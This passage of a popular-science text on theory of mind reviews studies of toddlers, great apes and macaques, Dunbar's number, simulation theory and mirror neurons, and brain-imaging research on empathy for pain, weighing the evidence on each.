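ManyBabies 2, a consortium of supporters and sceptics, decided to test this simpler ability first. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The team fixed its methods and main analyses before collecting the data.

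In the new cartoon, a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel that forks like an upside-down Y, comes out of one exit and hides in the box beside it. The bear follows, and while it is out of sight in the tunnel, the researchers measure which exit the viewer watches. These videos worked better than the old ones. In pilot tests, about 70% of first looks went to the correct exit, for both toddlers and adults.

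In the test, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear either watches this move or leaves after seeing the mouse enter the tunnel and returns when the mouse has finished hiding. Viewers who track what the bear knows should watch the mouse's exit more when the bear has seen the move.

Adults spent about 58% of their looking time on the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38% when it didn't (Bayes factor above 1,000 in favour of a difference). These percentages count only time spent looking at the exits. Toddlers showed the opposite pattern, with about 56% when the bear knew and 66% when it didn't (Bayes factor 21). Toddlers' first looks gave only weak evidence of any difference (Bayes factor 2.4). The full results appear in Zimmer (2025), *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*.

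The researchers expected toddlers either to track the bear's knowledge or to ignore it, and a reversal fits neither. They offer several explanations, all of them after the fact:

- The scenes may have been too busy. While the mouse changed boxes, adults glanced back and forth between mouse and bear, especially when the bear was watching, but toddlers mostly followed the mouse.
- Toddlers may have grown bored. The scene in which the bear knew resembled the four practice scenes, and toddlers' predictions had already become less accurate over those.
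- They may have been thinking harder than anyone expected, and watched the mouse's exit because they thought that the mouse would give the lost bear a clue.

Younger and older toddlers behaved alike, which counts against explanations that rely on memory, since memory improves considerably between 18 and 27 months. The third explanation is hard to test with these data, because a wrong answer would count as evidence of sophistication under it. For now, the largest study of its kind, which did not test false beliefs, does not support the claim that toddlers' eye movements reveal an understanding of what others know.

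Toddlers do better at tracking what others know when they have something to do. In a 1996 study by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds asking a parent for an out-of-reach toy were more likely to gesture towards its location if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there. In PsyPost's *18-month-olds tailor communication to others' knowledge, new study finds*, the researcher Tibor Tauzin said that infants "actively try to help their communicative partners by providing additional details" when those partners lack information or have it wrong. Zimmer found that 27-month-olds distinguish "know" from "think" and prefer the more certain speaker. Children probably begin to track others' knowledge well before they can reason reliably about others' false beliefs.

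### What apes know about other minds

In 1978 Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. In 2001 Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello let a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one, and found that the low-ranking animal preferred food that the dominant had not seen the experimenters hide. In 2008 Juliane Kaminski, Call and Tomasello found that chimpanzees could tell whether a competitor knew where food was, but not whether it held a false belief about the food's location.

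Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues then adapted the bear-and-ball design for apes in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016). Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched films in which a person in an ape suit hit a man and hid in one of two haystacks. The attacker ran off while the man was away fetching a stick. When the man came back, the researchers recorded which haystack the apes looked at first. Of the 30 apes that looked at either, 20 looked first at the one where the man should have thought his attacker was. In a second film, about a stolen stone, 17 of 22 looked first at the place where the man should have thought the stone was. If the apes had looked at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten for the first film and one time in sixty for the second.

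Heyes argued that submentalizing could also explain these looks, and proposed replacing the man with an object. If the man's movements or colours were steering the apes' eyes, an object that moved in the same way should steer them too. Krupenye and colleagues ran this control in 2017. The apes watched attentively but made far fewer predictive looks, with no significant preference for the correct side. This weakens Heyes's account but does not refute it, because apes may follow cues more closely when a living creature provides them.

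Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) designed a better control in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*. Each ape first handled a screen that looked solid from a distance. Up close, it was solid for some apes and see-through for others. All of them then watched a film in which a man stood behind such a screen while someone moved an object. Both groups saw the same film, so the film itself could not explain any difference in where they looked. Only the apes whose own screen had been solid looked where the man would wrongly search. They seem to have used their own experience to work out what he could see. They might still have been applying a rule that people search where they last had a clear view, but to apply it they would have to take into account what another individual can see.

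Macaques show a similar bias in where they look. In 2020 Takayuki Hayashi and colleagues temporarily silenced part of the macaque medial prefrontal cortex, and the bias disappeared. This is stronger evidence that the region matters than the human lesion studies provide, although it comes from a different species and task.

Claims about apes that rest on eye movements are open to doubt because the same method has failed so often with toddlers. Townrow and Krupenye (2025) instead studied pointing, a deliberate act, in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*. One person hid a treat under one of three cups while a second either watched or sat behind a barrier that blocked the view. The second person then asked where the treat was and waited, and the bonobo got the treat if that person found it. The bonobos pointed to the cup sooner and more often when their partner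 had not seen the hiding.

This experiment closely resembles O'Neill's with two-year-olds. But it tested only three bonobos, all of them used to working with people, and one of them, Kanzi, was famous for learning to communicate with symbols. They may have learned over many encounters that a person behind a barrier needs prompting. The experiment also doesn't test false belief, because the partner had no belief about the location. It does show that at least some apes can change what they tell someone according to what that person has seen.

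### Did social life make primates clever?

Usefulness alone does not explain why the ability to keep track of what others know evolved, because animals never acquire many useful abilities and large brains use a lot of energy. In his 1976 essay *The Social Function of Intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked why apes are so clever. The gorillas he had watched in Rwanda had plenty of food and few enemies, and he thought their daily lives demanded far less intelligence than the puzzles apes solve in laboratories. He reasoned that natural selection would not maintain an ability that uses so much energy if animals did not need it.

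His answer was that other apes pose the hard problems. Members of a group depend on one another for protection and for learning how to live, but they also compete for food, mates and rank. Unlike a fruit tree, a rival reacts to an animal's plans, so each animal has to guess what the other will do, as in chess. If the cleverer animals leave more offspring, the next generation faces cleverer rivals, and the pressure to be clever continues.

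The idea became known as the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, after a collection that Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten edited in 1988. In one of their examples, a young baboon named Paul came across an adult female who had just dug up a nutritious root. He looked around and screamed. His mother, who had been out of sight, ran up and chased the female away, and Paul ate the root. He may have understood that his mother would believe he was under attack. Or he may have screamed in a similar situation before, perhaps from real fear, and learned that it brought him food. Byrne and Nadia Corp later compared primate species and found more reports of deception in those with a larger neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. This result fits both explanations, because a larger brain may also help an animal learn tricks.

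### Dunbar's number

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar turned the argument into a measurable prediction, the social brain hypothesis. If the difficulty lies in keeping track of relationships, it should grow quickly with group size, because a group of *N* animals contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. A group of 5 has 10 pairs, and a group of 50 has 1,225. Species that live in larger groups should therefore have more neocortex.

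In 1992 Dunbar compared groups of related primate species by their neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The ratio accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in group size, and the best-fitting line was:

log₁₀(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio)

The human ratio is about 4.1, and its logarithm is 0.613. Multiplying this by 3.389 and adding 0.093 gives 2.17, the logarithm of a group size of 148. This is Dunbar's number, usually rounded to 150 and described as the number of stable relationships a person can maintain. Dunbar noted that many traditional villages and military companies are about this size. But human groups come in many sizes, so some will always be close to 150.

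The formula is very sensitive to the ratio. A human ratio of 3.8 would give a group of 114, and one of 4.4 would give 188. The prediction is also an extrapolation, because no other living primate has a ratio as high as ours. Dunbar's 95% interval ran from 100 to 231, but he treated each group of species as an independent piece of evidence. Chimpanzees and bonobos have similar brains partly because they inherited them from a common ancestor, so they shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

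In *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind (2021) allowed for shared ancestry when estimating human group size from primate brains. One set of methods put the average group at 69 to 109 people, with a 95% interval from 4 to 520. Another put it at 16 to 42, with an interval from 2 to 336. They concluded that nobody can derive a limit on human group size in this way. Even so, people may well have a limit on how many friends they can keep up with.

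### Fruit or company?

The idea that social life contributed to the growth of primate brains faces a more serious challenge from diet than from the wide interval for humans. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham analysed more than 140 species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size or other measures of social life did, after allowing for body size and shared ancestry. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body weight. Leaves are easy to find, but fruit-eaters have to remember where the trees are and when the fruit ripens. Fruit also provides more energy, which helps to fuel a larger brain.

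Dunbar and his colleague Susanne Shultz reply that the hypothesis is about the neocortex, whereas DeCasien and her colleagues measured the whole brain. They also distinguish why primates needed large brains from how they got the energy to grow them. Fruit might have supplied the energy even if the need was social. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a correlation between diet and brain size is then evidence neither for it nor against it. Group size is also a crude measure of social difficulty. Wildebeest live in enormous herds but don't need to remember who is allied with whom.

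All these comparisons use brain size as a stand-in for intelligence, and most don't measure mind reading. In *Reading wild minds*, Marie Devaine and colleagues (2017) tried to measure it by having 39 animals from seven primate species, from lemurs to chimpanzees, play simple games against an algorithm. A familiar caregiver made the algorithm's moves. The researchers looked for animals that adjusted to an opponent that was adjusting to them, as in the inspection game that Hsieh's patients played. Species with larger brains were more likely to play this way, and group size mattered much less. Even the best players fell short of people. Seven species are too few to settle the question, but the result suggests that primates may have evolved capable brains first, for whatever reason, and then used them to read one another.

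## Do people understand others by simulating them, and what do mirror neurons show?

Apes that had handled a screen seemed to use that experience to work out what a man behind one could see. People may likewise understand others by using their own minds as a model. Philosophers call this idea simulation theory. Its main rival is theory-theory, the idea that people apply a body of knowledge about how minds work.

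Both accounts try to explain theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe beliefs and wants directly, yet people use them to predict what others will do. The developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman take the word more literally. They argue that children build a theory of the mind and revise it when evidence contradicts it, which would explain why they start to pass the Sally–Anne task at about four. In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately proposed that people instead understand others by simulating them, and Alvin Goldman developed the idea from 1989.

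### Two missed flights

In 1982 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who shared a car to the airport, got stuck in traffic and arrived half an hour after both their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight had left on time, but Mr Tees's had been delayed and had left only five minutes before they arrived. 96% of people said Mr Tees would be more upset, although both men had expected to miss their flights and both did.

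On the theory-theory account, a reader knows a general rule, such as that people are more upset by a loss they nearly avoided. She notices that Mr Tees came closer to avoiding his loss and concludes that he is more upset. She doesn't need to feel anything herself.

On the simulation account, she imagines hearing that her own flight left five minutes ago. Her mind responds to the pretend news roughly as it would to real news, and she feels some frustration. She does the same for Mr Crane, feels less frustrated, and attributes the stronger reaction to Mr Tees. She doesn't need a rule about near misses, because she can rely on her own reactions. But she has to run the process "offline", so that she doesn't act on the imagined frustration, and set aside anything she knows or feels that the traveller doesn't.

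### Errors that might separate the accounts

Both accounts predict that people will answer correctly here, so researchers have looked at mistakes. If people simulate others, their own knowledge and feelings should sometimes bias their predictions. If they apply a theory, their mistakes should come from flaws in the theory, and need not be biased toward their own state.

People's own feelings and knowledge do sometimes leak into their judgments of others. In 2003 Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym whether hikers lost without food or water would suffer more from hunger or thirst. About 60% of those who hadn't yet exercised said thirst, compared with about 90% of those who had just finished. In 2007 Susan Birch and Paul Bloom found that adults who knew where someone had moved a girl's violin thought she was more likely to look there than adults who didn't know, although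 she couldn't have known where it was. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt later repeated that experiment with many more people and found a much smaller effect.

Leaks don't settle the question, though, because a theory can produce them too. Wang and Leslie suggest that people's theory includes the rule that others usually share their beliefs. Anyone who applied that rule too readily would make the same mistakes as someone who simulated others carelessly.

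Mistakes that simulation would not produce are more informative, and Saxe used them to argue against simulation theory in 2005. One of her examples came from research by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich, in which spouses overestimated how much their partners would claim credit and dodge blame. People who used their own minds to simulate others would not expect others to be more biased than themselves.

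A lottery experiment also seemed to count against simulation theory. In 1975 Ellen Langer sold one-dollar tickets to office workers and then offered to buy them back. Workers who had chosen their own ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and those who had been handed one asked for $1.96. Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and colleagues found that observers didn't predict this difference, although simulating the workers' decisions should have allowed them to. But other researchers had trouble reproducing Langer's effect, and simulation theorists replied that the observers had imagined the wrong situation. Simulation theorists could explain away almost any failed prediction this way, and theory-theorists can do something similar by adding another rule to their theory.

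### Mixed accounts

Most researchers now accept that people use some mixture of simulation and knowledge about how minds work. Heal thinks simulation works best for reasoning. To predict what a friend will conclude from some evidence, you can think about the evidence yourself. But imagining that you are drunk doesn't make you reason like a drunk person, so to predict a drunk person's reasoning you need to know what alcohol does. Nichols and Stich propose that people begin by assuming others share their beliefs, and then correct that assumption using what they know.

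Goldman's later view, set out in 2006, is also a hybrid. In high-level simulation, people deliberately imagine another's situation, guided partly by general knowledge. In low-level simulation, or mirroring, seeing someone's action or expression automatically produces a matching state in the observer. In Jamali's recordings, the dmPFC cells that tracked other people's beliefs did not track beliefs that patients imagined holding themselves. This counts against high-level simulation in that region, although the control was small. The main evidence for mirroring comes from monkeys.

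### The Parma recordings

In 1991 Vittorio Gallese and Giacomo Rizzolatti, at the University of Parma, were recording from single neurons in the macaque premotor cortex, which helps plan movements. According to Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons*, Gallese picked up some objects to show a monkey before an experiment. Cells that had fired when the monkey grasped the objects fired again when Gallese grasped them.

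In 1996 the team reported that 92 of the 532 cells they had recorded in a premotor area called F5 behaved in this way, and named them mirror neurons. Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues (2022) describe the strict criteria in *Mirror neurons 30 years later*. A cell had to respond to another's action, but not to the object alone or to a tool doing the same job. It also had to fire when the monkey acted in the dark, so that the sight of its own hand couldn't explain the response. About 30% of the cells preferred the same grip, such as a pinch between finger and thumb, whether the monkey was acting or watching. Most of the others matched less exactly. For example, a cell might fire when the monkey pinched something but respond to the sight of any grasp.

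In 1998 Gallese and Goldman linked mirror neurons to simulation theory. Some of the motor cells that fire when a monkey plans to grasp something also fire when it sees someone else grasp, so its motor system enters a state like the other individual's. Simulation theory predicts this match, whereas theory-theory gives no reason to expect it, because applying rules about grasping doesn't require the observer to prepare a grasp. The observer could then work backwards from the motor plan to the goal that would normally produce it. Gallese and Goldman suggested only that the cells might be a precursor of human mind reading.

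The brain also has to simulate an action without performing it, and there is some evidence of how that might work. Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues (2009), in *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties*, tested 64 cells in premotor area F5 that send signals towards the spinal cord. About half changed their firing when the monkey watched a grip. Seventeen that fired when the monkey grasped food stopped firing when it watched a grip, which may help to stop it from moving.

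### Three meanings of "action understanding"

The Parma group proposed that mirror neurons provide "action understanding". Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2019), in *Conceptualizing and testing action understanding*, show that researchers have used the phrase for three different abilities. Someone twisting the lid of a jar illustrates them:

| Ability | What the observer works out | Example |
|---|---|---|
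| Action identification | Which movement the body is making | Gripping and turning |
| Goal identification | The immediate result the person is after | Opening the jar |
| Intention identification | The mental state behind the action | Wanting to make a child's lunch |

Only intention identification is theory of mind in the full sense. People can reach the same goal through different movements, such as opening a jar by twisting the lid or levering it up with a knife, and one movement can serve many intentions. If mirror neurons match movements, they may therefore help only with action identification. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports little more than that.

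### Grips and movements, or intentions?

In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, Heyes and Catmur (2022) reviewed ten years of pattern analysis, patient studies and brain stimulation. They concluded that the areas thought to contain mirror neurons help people tell one type of grip from another and copy movements, but do not seem to help people infer why someone is acting.

Speech provides a test of the stronger claim. Gregory Hickok argued that if people used one mechanism both to produce and to understand an action, damage to it should abolish both abilities. But patients with damage to the brain areas for producing speech can often still understand it. Heyes and Catmur accept, however, that the motor system helps listeners tell speech sounds apart in noisy conditions.

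In *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022) tried to separate a movement from its purpose by using the same pictures for both. Thirty-six volunteers read a phrase describing either a movement ("to turn") or its purpose ("to open"), then judged whether a photograph of a miming hand matched it. During the task, they received magnetic pulses either to disrupt the left inferior frontal gyrus, which researchers regard as the human counterpart of F5, or to the top of the head as a comparison.

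Volunteers took 885 milliseconds on average with the frontal pulses and 788 with the comparison pulses. For pictures of household appliances, the difference was smaller and not significant. The frontal pulses slowed judgments of movement and purpose equally, and the people slowed most on movements were also slowed most on purposes. Thompson and colleagues infer that an observer must identify a movement before working out its purpose, and that the frontal region contributes only to the earlier step. This last claim is less secure than the rest because, after they allowed for the slowing on movements, the evidence against an effect on purposes was weak, at about 2.6 to 1.

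Their scans of 37 people doing the same task fit this reading better. They picked out 21 places active both when volunteers moved and when they watched movements. Nine responded when volunteers identified hand movements, but none of the 21 responded more to purposes than to movements. The extra activity for purposes appeared in mentalizing regions, including the precuneus and the left angular gyrus, which lies in or beside the TPJ. But "to open" is closer to an immediate goal than to a hidden motive, so the task doesn't test very deep intentions.

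Some evidence does suggest that mirror areas register other people's intentions. People reach for a bottle slightly differently depending on whether they intend to drink or pour, and Koul, Cavallo and colleagues (2018), in *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features*, tested whether mirror areas register the difference. Twenty volunteers watched videos that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle, and they judged the intention correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An algorithm distinguished the two intentions 78% of the time using patterns of activity in the inferior parietal lobule, a region that also contains mirror neurons in monkeys, and 68% of the time using patterns in the inferior frontal gyrus.

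However, the algorithm did just as well (78%) with activity in the left calcarine sulcus, which handles early vision. Few people think early visual cortex processes intentions, so the decoding may show only that the movements looked different. The researchers had also chosen the clips in which the difference was easiest to see. Stronger support comes from a 2020 stimulation experiment, cited by Bonini and colleagues, in which disrupting the inferior parietal lobule made people worse at judging intentions from hand movements. Thompson and colleagues didn't stimulate that region. Mirror areas may therefore help to identify an intention when the movement itself reveals it, but movements with different intentions can look much the same, such as raising a hand to hail a taxi or to swat a wasp.

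The latest monkey recordings also suggest that mirror neurons represent movements. Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, recorded 433 premotor cells while macaques grasped objects or watched a person do so. Of these, 285 were active in both conditions, but only 67 of the 240 analysed in detail showed a similar ranking of responses to the grips when the monkey acted and when it watched. Because of those 67 cells, the researchers could train an algorithm on activity during the monkey's own grasps and use it to recognise the person's. Activity across the cells followed the changing shape and motion of the hand. When the monkey watched, this activity did not indicate which grip was coming until the person's hand moved, even though each object was always grasped with the same grip.

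### Do mirror neurons come from learning?

Gallese, Rizzolatti and others have treated mirror neurons as an adaptation that natural selection favoured because it helped animals understand others. Heyes thinks that ordinary learning produces the cells, and she prefers a similarly general explanation for the toddlers' eye movements. Cook, Bird and colleagues (2014) set out her account of the cells in *Mirror neurons*.

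On this view, the cells that respond to the sight of a grasp have no systematic connection at birth to the cells that produce one. When a baby watches its own hand close on a toy, or sees a parent copy its grasp, both groups of cells fire together and the connections between them strengthen. Eventually the sight of someone else's grasp is enough to activate the motor cells.

Associative learning depends on whether one event predicts the other, as well as on how often they occur together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a baby sees a grasp 80% of the time when it grasps and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Grasping then predicts seeing a grasp, so the connection between the two should grow. If the baby saw a grasp 80% of the time either way, grasping wouldn't predict seeing one, and the baby should learn little, however many pairings there were.

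This account explains why some F5 cells fire both when a monkey sees a person put food down and when the monkey picks it up. Matching can't explain the response because the actions differ, but the monkey reliably picks up the food after the person puts it down.

The account also predicts that training can rewire the system. In 2007 Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes trained volunteers to move their little finger when they saw an index finger move, and their index finger when they saw a little finger move. Watching a finger move normally makes the matching muscle more ready to move. After the training, the little finger's muscle became more ready to move when volunteers watched an index finger than when they watched a little finger. Heyes told BrainFacts, in *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research*, that mirror neurons are very easy to make and very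 easy to stop from working as mirror neurons.

Bonini and colleagues, who include Gallese, agree that experience tunes mirror neurons but think genes may lay down the basic wiring. They cite a monkey with an unusual genetic variant. The monkey lacked the medial frontal cells that normally respond to others' actions, even though the variant doesn't impair associative learning. This evidence comes from a single animal, and nobody has recorded mirror neurons in newborns.

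Resolving the debate over where mirror neurons come from wouldn't settle what they do. Press, Heyes and Kilner point out in *Learning to understand others' actions* that cells produced by associative learning could still help people interpret what others are doing. Reading, similarly, is useful even though people have to learn it.

### Mirror-like cells in rodents

Some evidence of innate mirroring comes from mice. Bai (2023) reports in *Scientists discover mirror neurons in mice and find they're tuned to aggression* that Stanford researchers found cells in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, that were active when a male mouse fought and when it watched others fight through a clear divider. The cells responded even in mice that had never fought or seen a fight, which is hard to explain if mirroring comes from paired experience of doing and seeing an action. Inhibiting the cells made mice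 attack intruders a third as often. Activating them made mice attack three times as often, and they also attacked females and threatened their own reflections.

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, found a similar overlap in the same region. About 70% of the cells that contributed to a lasting pattern of activity during fighting also contributed to it during watching. This pattern may reflect how aggressive the animal's internal state is.

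Hickok objects that these aren't mirror neurons, because the term originally meant motor cells. The neurons also respond to smell when the mouse fights but to sight when it watches. More importantly, a mouse that becomes ready to fight when it sees a fight might simply be preparing for trouble, without understanding anything about the fighters.

Results from the movement areas of rodent cortex conflict. Bonini and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found mirror-like cells for grasping in the motor cortex of rats. Tombaz, Dunn and colleagues looked for such cells in mice that reached for food pellets or ran on a wheel (*Action representation in the mouse parieto-frontal network*, 2020). They found clear responses when the mice performed these actions, but not when they watched another mouse perform them.

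### Recordings from single cells in people

In 2010 Roy Mukamel and colleagues recorded from 1,177 cells in epilepsy patients who performed or watched grasps and facial expressions. Some cells responded both when patients performed an action and when they watched it. These cells were in the supplementary motor area and around the hippocampus. The surgeons had placed the electrodes where treatment required them, which did not include the human counterpart of F5.

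Newer evidence comes from people with paralysis who have electrodes in their brains to control computers or robotic arms. They can't perform the actions, so researchers compare watching with trying or intending to move. Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, recorded from two such people. In one, 220 motor cortex signals responded when he intended to lift, slide or turn something, and 50 when he watched a video of it. (Most signals combined several cells.) In the superior parietal lobule, 139 signals responded to intending and 88 to watching, and the activity distinguished the actions in similar ways in both conditions. When one participant saw one action while intending another, the parietal signals reflected the observed action only if it mattered to the task, which should not happen if mirroring is automatic.

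Brown University's *Brain-computer interface study sheds light on neural activity during observation* (2026) describes a BrainGate study that found more mirroring in the motor cortex. Two participants watched a human hand, a humanlike robot hand, a three-pronged claw and a cube perform grips. Their responses were stronger when the gripper looked more human. One participant's responses to a set of moving dots increased after he suddenly realised that they formed a hand. Jacob Gusman, who led the study, concludes that the activity comes from a network rather than from specialised mirror cells. Responses would also vary with resemblance if people learned to connect seeing a grip with making one by watching their own hands, since learned responses usually weaken as things look less like the original.

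### What the defenders now claim

Bonini and colleagues accept much of this. They no longer think the brain simply matches each observed action to the observer's own plan for it. They describe a "mirror mechanism" that involves several types of cell, some of which respond only to others' actions, and helps animals choose a suitable response. Someone who sees a friend throw a ball, for example, prepares to catch it. Bonini and colleagues extend the mechanism to emotions and pain, where the meaning of shared activity is also disputed. They concede that there is no conclusive evidence for the "broken mirror" account of autism.

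This version fits the data better, but it loses much of the original link with simulation theory. Gallese and Goldman's argument depended on the observer entering the same state as the person observed, and a catcher's motor plan differs from a thrower's. This version is also harder to test, because a cell can count as part of the mechanism whether it matches an action, responds to it differently or falls silent.

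Simulation theory doesn't depend on mirror neurons. A reader can imagine missing a flight by five minutes, as the fictional Mr Tees does, without seeing any movement to mirror. Whatever process she uses to predict his frustration has to start from a story.

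## Is another person's pain felt as one's own?

Mirror neurons are active both when an animal makes a movement and when it sees another make it. If feelings work in a similar way, an observer's brain should respond to seeing someone hurt much as it does when she is hurt herself. Researchers have tested this mostly with pain, which they can deliver safely and in measured doses to either person.

### Couples in the scanner

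In *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004), Tania Singer and colleagues at University College London scanned women whose partners were in the same room. Sixteen couples took part, according to Innovations Report's *Feeling empathy for a loved-one*. The researchers shocked the back of either the woman's or her partner's right hand, and she could see both hands in a mirror. Coloured flashes on a screen showed who was about to get a shock and whether it would hurt. The painful shocks felt about as bad as a bee sting, writes Katy Love in *I feel your pain*. The woman couldn't see her partner's face, so her response depended mostly on knowing what was happening to him.

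Pain has a sensory side, such as where it is, and an unpleasant side, and the two rely on partly different brain regions. The women's own shocks activated regions for both. Their partners' shocks activated the anterior insula in both hemispheres and the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with unpleasantness. They did not activate the sensorimotor cortex or the back of the insula, which help register where pain is. Singer and her colleagues concluded that people share the unpleasantness of a loved one's pain but not the bodily sensation. Women with higher empathy scores showed stronger responses in the two shared regions, though 16 people are too few for a reliable correlation.

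Many later studies found the same overlap, and the 2025 review *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* still describes empathy as using the networks that process our own emotions.

### What overlap leaves open

Suppose a region contains two voxels, and a person's own pain raises the signal by 3 units in voxel A and 1 in voxel B, while watching someone else's pain raises it by 1 in A and 3 in B. The average is 2 both times, so the region seems to respond the same way even though the patterns are opposite. Even identical patterns could come from different cells within each voxel. *Social Exclusion Amplifies Behavioral Responses to Physical Pain via Insular Neuromodulation* reports that the responses of insula cells to social and physical pain do not overlap in rodents. Being excluded differs from watching another animal suffer, but the result shows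 that one region can process two kinds of distress with separate cells.

The shared activity may also have little to do with pain. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, point out that the anterior insula and anterior cingulate are among the most frequently active regions in a database of more than 3,500 imaging studies of all kinds. These regions may respond to anything salient (attention-grabbing) or unpleasant, and a signal that your partner is about to get a painful shock is both.

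*Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?*, a 2018 meta-analysis, compared empathy for pain with empathy for other kinds of distress. Both kinds of empathy activated the left anterior insula and part of the cingulate. Some parts of the insula and cingulate responded more to others' pain, and no region responded more to other distress. This could mean that part of the response is specific to pain, or just that others' pain is a stronger stimulus than a sad face.

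### Separate signatures

Krishnan and colleagues looked for patterns of brain activity that track how much pain a person reports. They gave 28 people painful heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on the forearm or foot. In other trials, the volunteers looked at photographs of injured hands and feet, imagined the injuries happening to themselves, and rated the pain.

The researchers used a "signature", which is a set of weights, one for each voxel. Multiplying each voxel's activity (*a*) by its weight (*w*) and adding up the results gives a single score:

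score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

In the two-voxel example, weights of +1 for A and −1 for B give a score of 2 for felt pain and −2 for observed pain. Krishnan and colleagues used a signature from earlier research for felt pain and built a new one for observed pain, which they tested on people whose data they had not used to build it.

| Signature | Telling high from low felt pain | Telling high from low observed pain | Main regions |
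|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pain | 100% | 32% | Anterior insula, anterior cingulate, back of the insula, secondary somatosensory cortex |
| Observed pain | 64% | 100% | dmPFC, TPJ, posterior cingulate, amygdala |

Neither accuracy, 32% or 64%, differed reliably from chance (50%). The signature for observed pain relied largely on regions involved in thinking about minds. Even within the anterior insula and anterior cingulate, the weights for felt and observed pain were negatively correlated (−.31 and −.41).

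This is strong evidence that observed pain is not just a weaker copy of felt pain, but it doesn't rule out some overlap between them. Heat on the skin and photographs differ in many ways besides whose pain it is, and an algorithm trained on one will use any features specific to it. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss shared patterns. Also, all their photographs showed injuries, so they compared more pain with less, rather than with no pain.

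### Signs of partial sharing

Other pattern analyses do find overlap between felt and observed pain. Corrado Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues trained an algorithm to detect when people felt painful heat on the hand. Using activity in part of the right insula, the algorithm could also detect when they were looking at a photograph of a hand in pain, and an algorithm trained on the photographs could detect the painful heat. But Krishnan and colleagues note that the shared patterns in this line of research also responded to disgust and unfairness, which suggests that people share unpleasantness in general rather than pain specifically.

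Zhou and colleagues found better evidence of a response specific to pain. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* reports a pattern of activity in the middle of the insula that appeared when people saw either injured limbs or pained faces, but did not reflect negative emotion or arousal in general. A brain signature the researchers built from both kinds of picture also distinguished levels of heat pain in a separate group of people.

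The disagreement may partly reflect differences between people. As many as a quarter of people say they feel pain in their own body when they see someone hurt. Li, Racey and colleagues (2024), in *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, applied the felt-pain signature to data from 175 people who had looked at photographs of painful and harmless scenes. Signature scores were higher for the painful scenes in two of the three datasets, mainly because of people who report such feelings. In the newest dataset, people who don't report them showed no difference in scores between painful and harmless scenes.

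The same group then scanned these volunteers while they or an experimenter supposedly received shocks, a design close to Singer's. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) reports that an algorithm distinguished a person's own shocks from the experimenter's less accurately in people who say they feel others' pain. Average brain activity did not differ between these people and the other volunteers. The two studies used largely the same people, so their results support each other less than they seem to.

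Most evidence suggests that location is the aspect of another person's pain that people share least. Sun, Petre and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Functional Mapping of Imagined and Experienced Pain*, scanned nine people for more than seven hours each while they felt or imagined pain at eight places on the body. Imagined and felt pain shared broad patterns of brain activity, but imagining pain did not reliably reactivate the patterns specific to each place. The volunteers were not watching another person, so this is only indirect evidence about empathy. In a 2026 study of 54 people, *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses*, felt and observed pain produced similar patterns in the anterior insula and anterior cingulate. Fearfully expecting pain for oneself and for someone else also produced similar patterns in the right anterior insula, as the salience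 account would predict.

### Dulling one's own pain

Pattern analyses only show correlations, whereas the placebo painkiller that Lamm's group used changes how much pain people feel. In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) scanned 102 people while they received shocks and watched another person receive them. About half had taken the placebo.

The placebo group rated their own pain lower than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations. They also rated the other person's pain lower (0.52) and found it less unpleasant to watch (0.44). Their activity in the anterior insula and the cingulate was lower by similar amounts for their own pain (0.46) and the other person's (0.40), although the second difference was only just significant in a one-tailed test.

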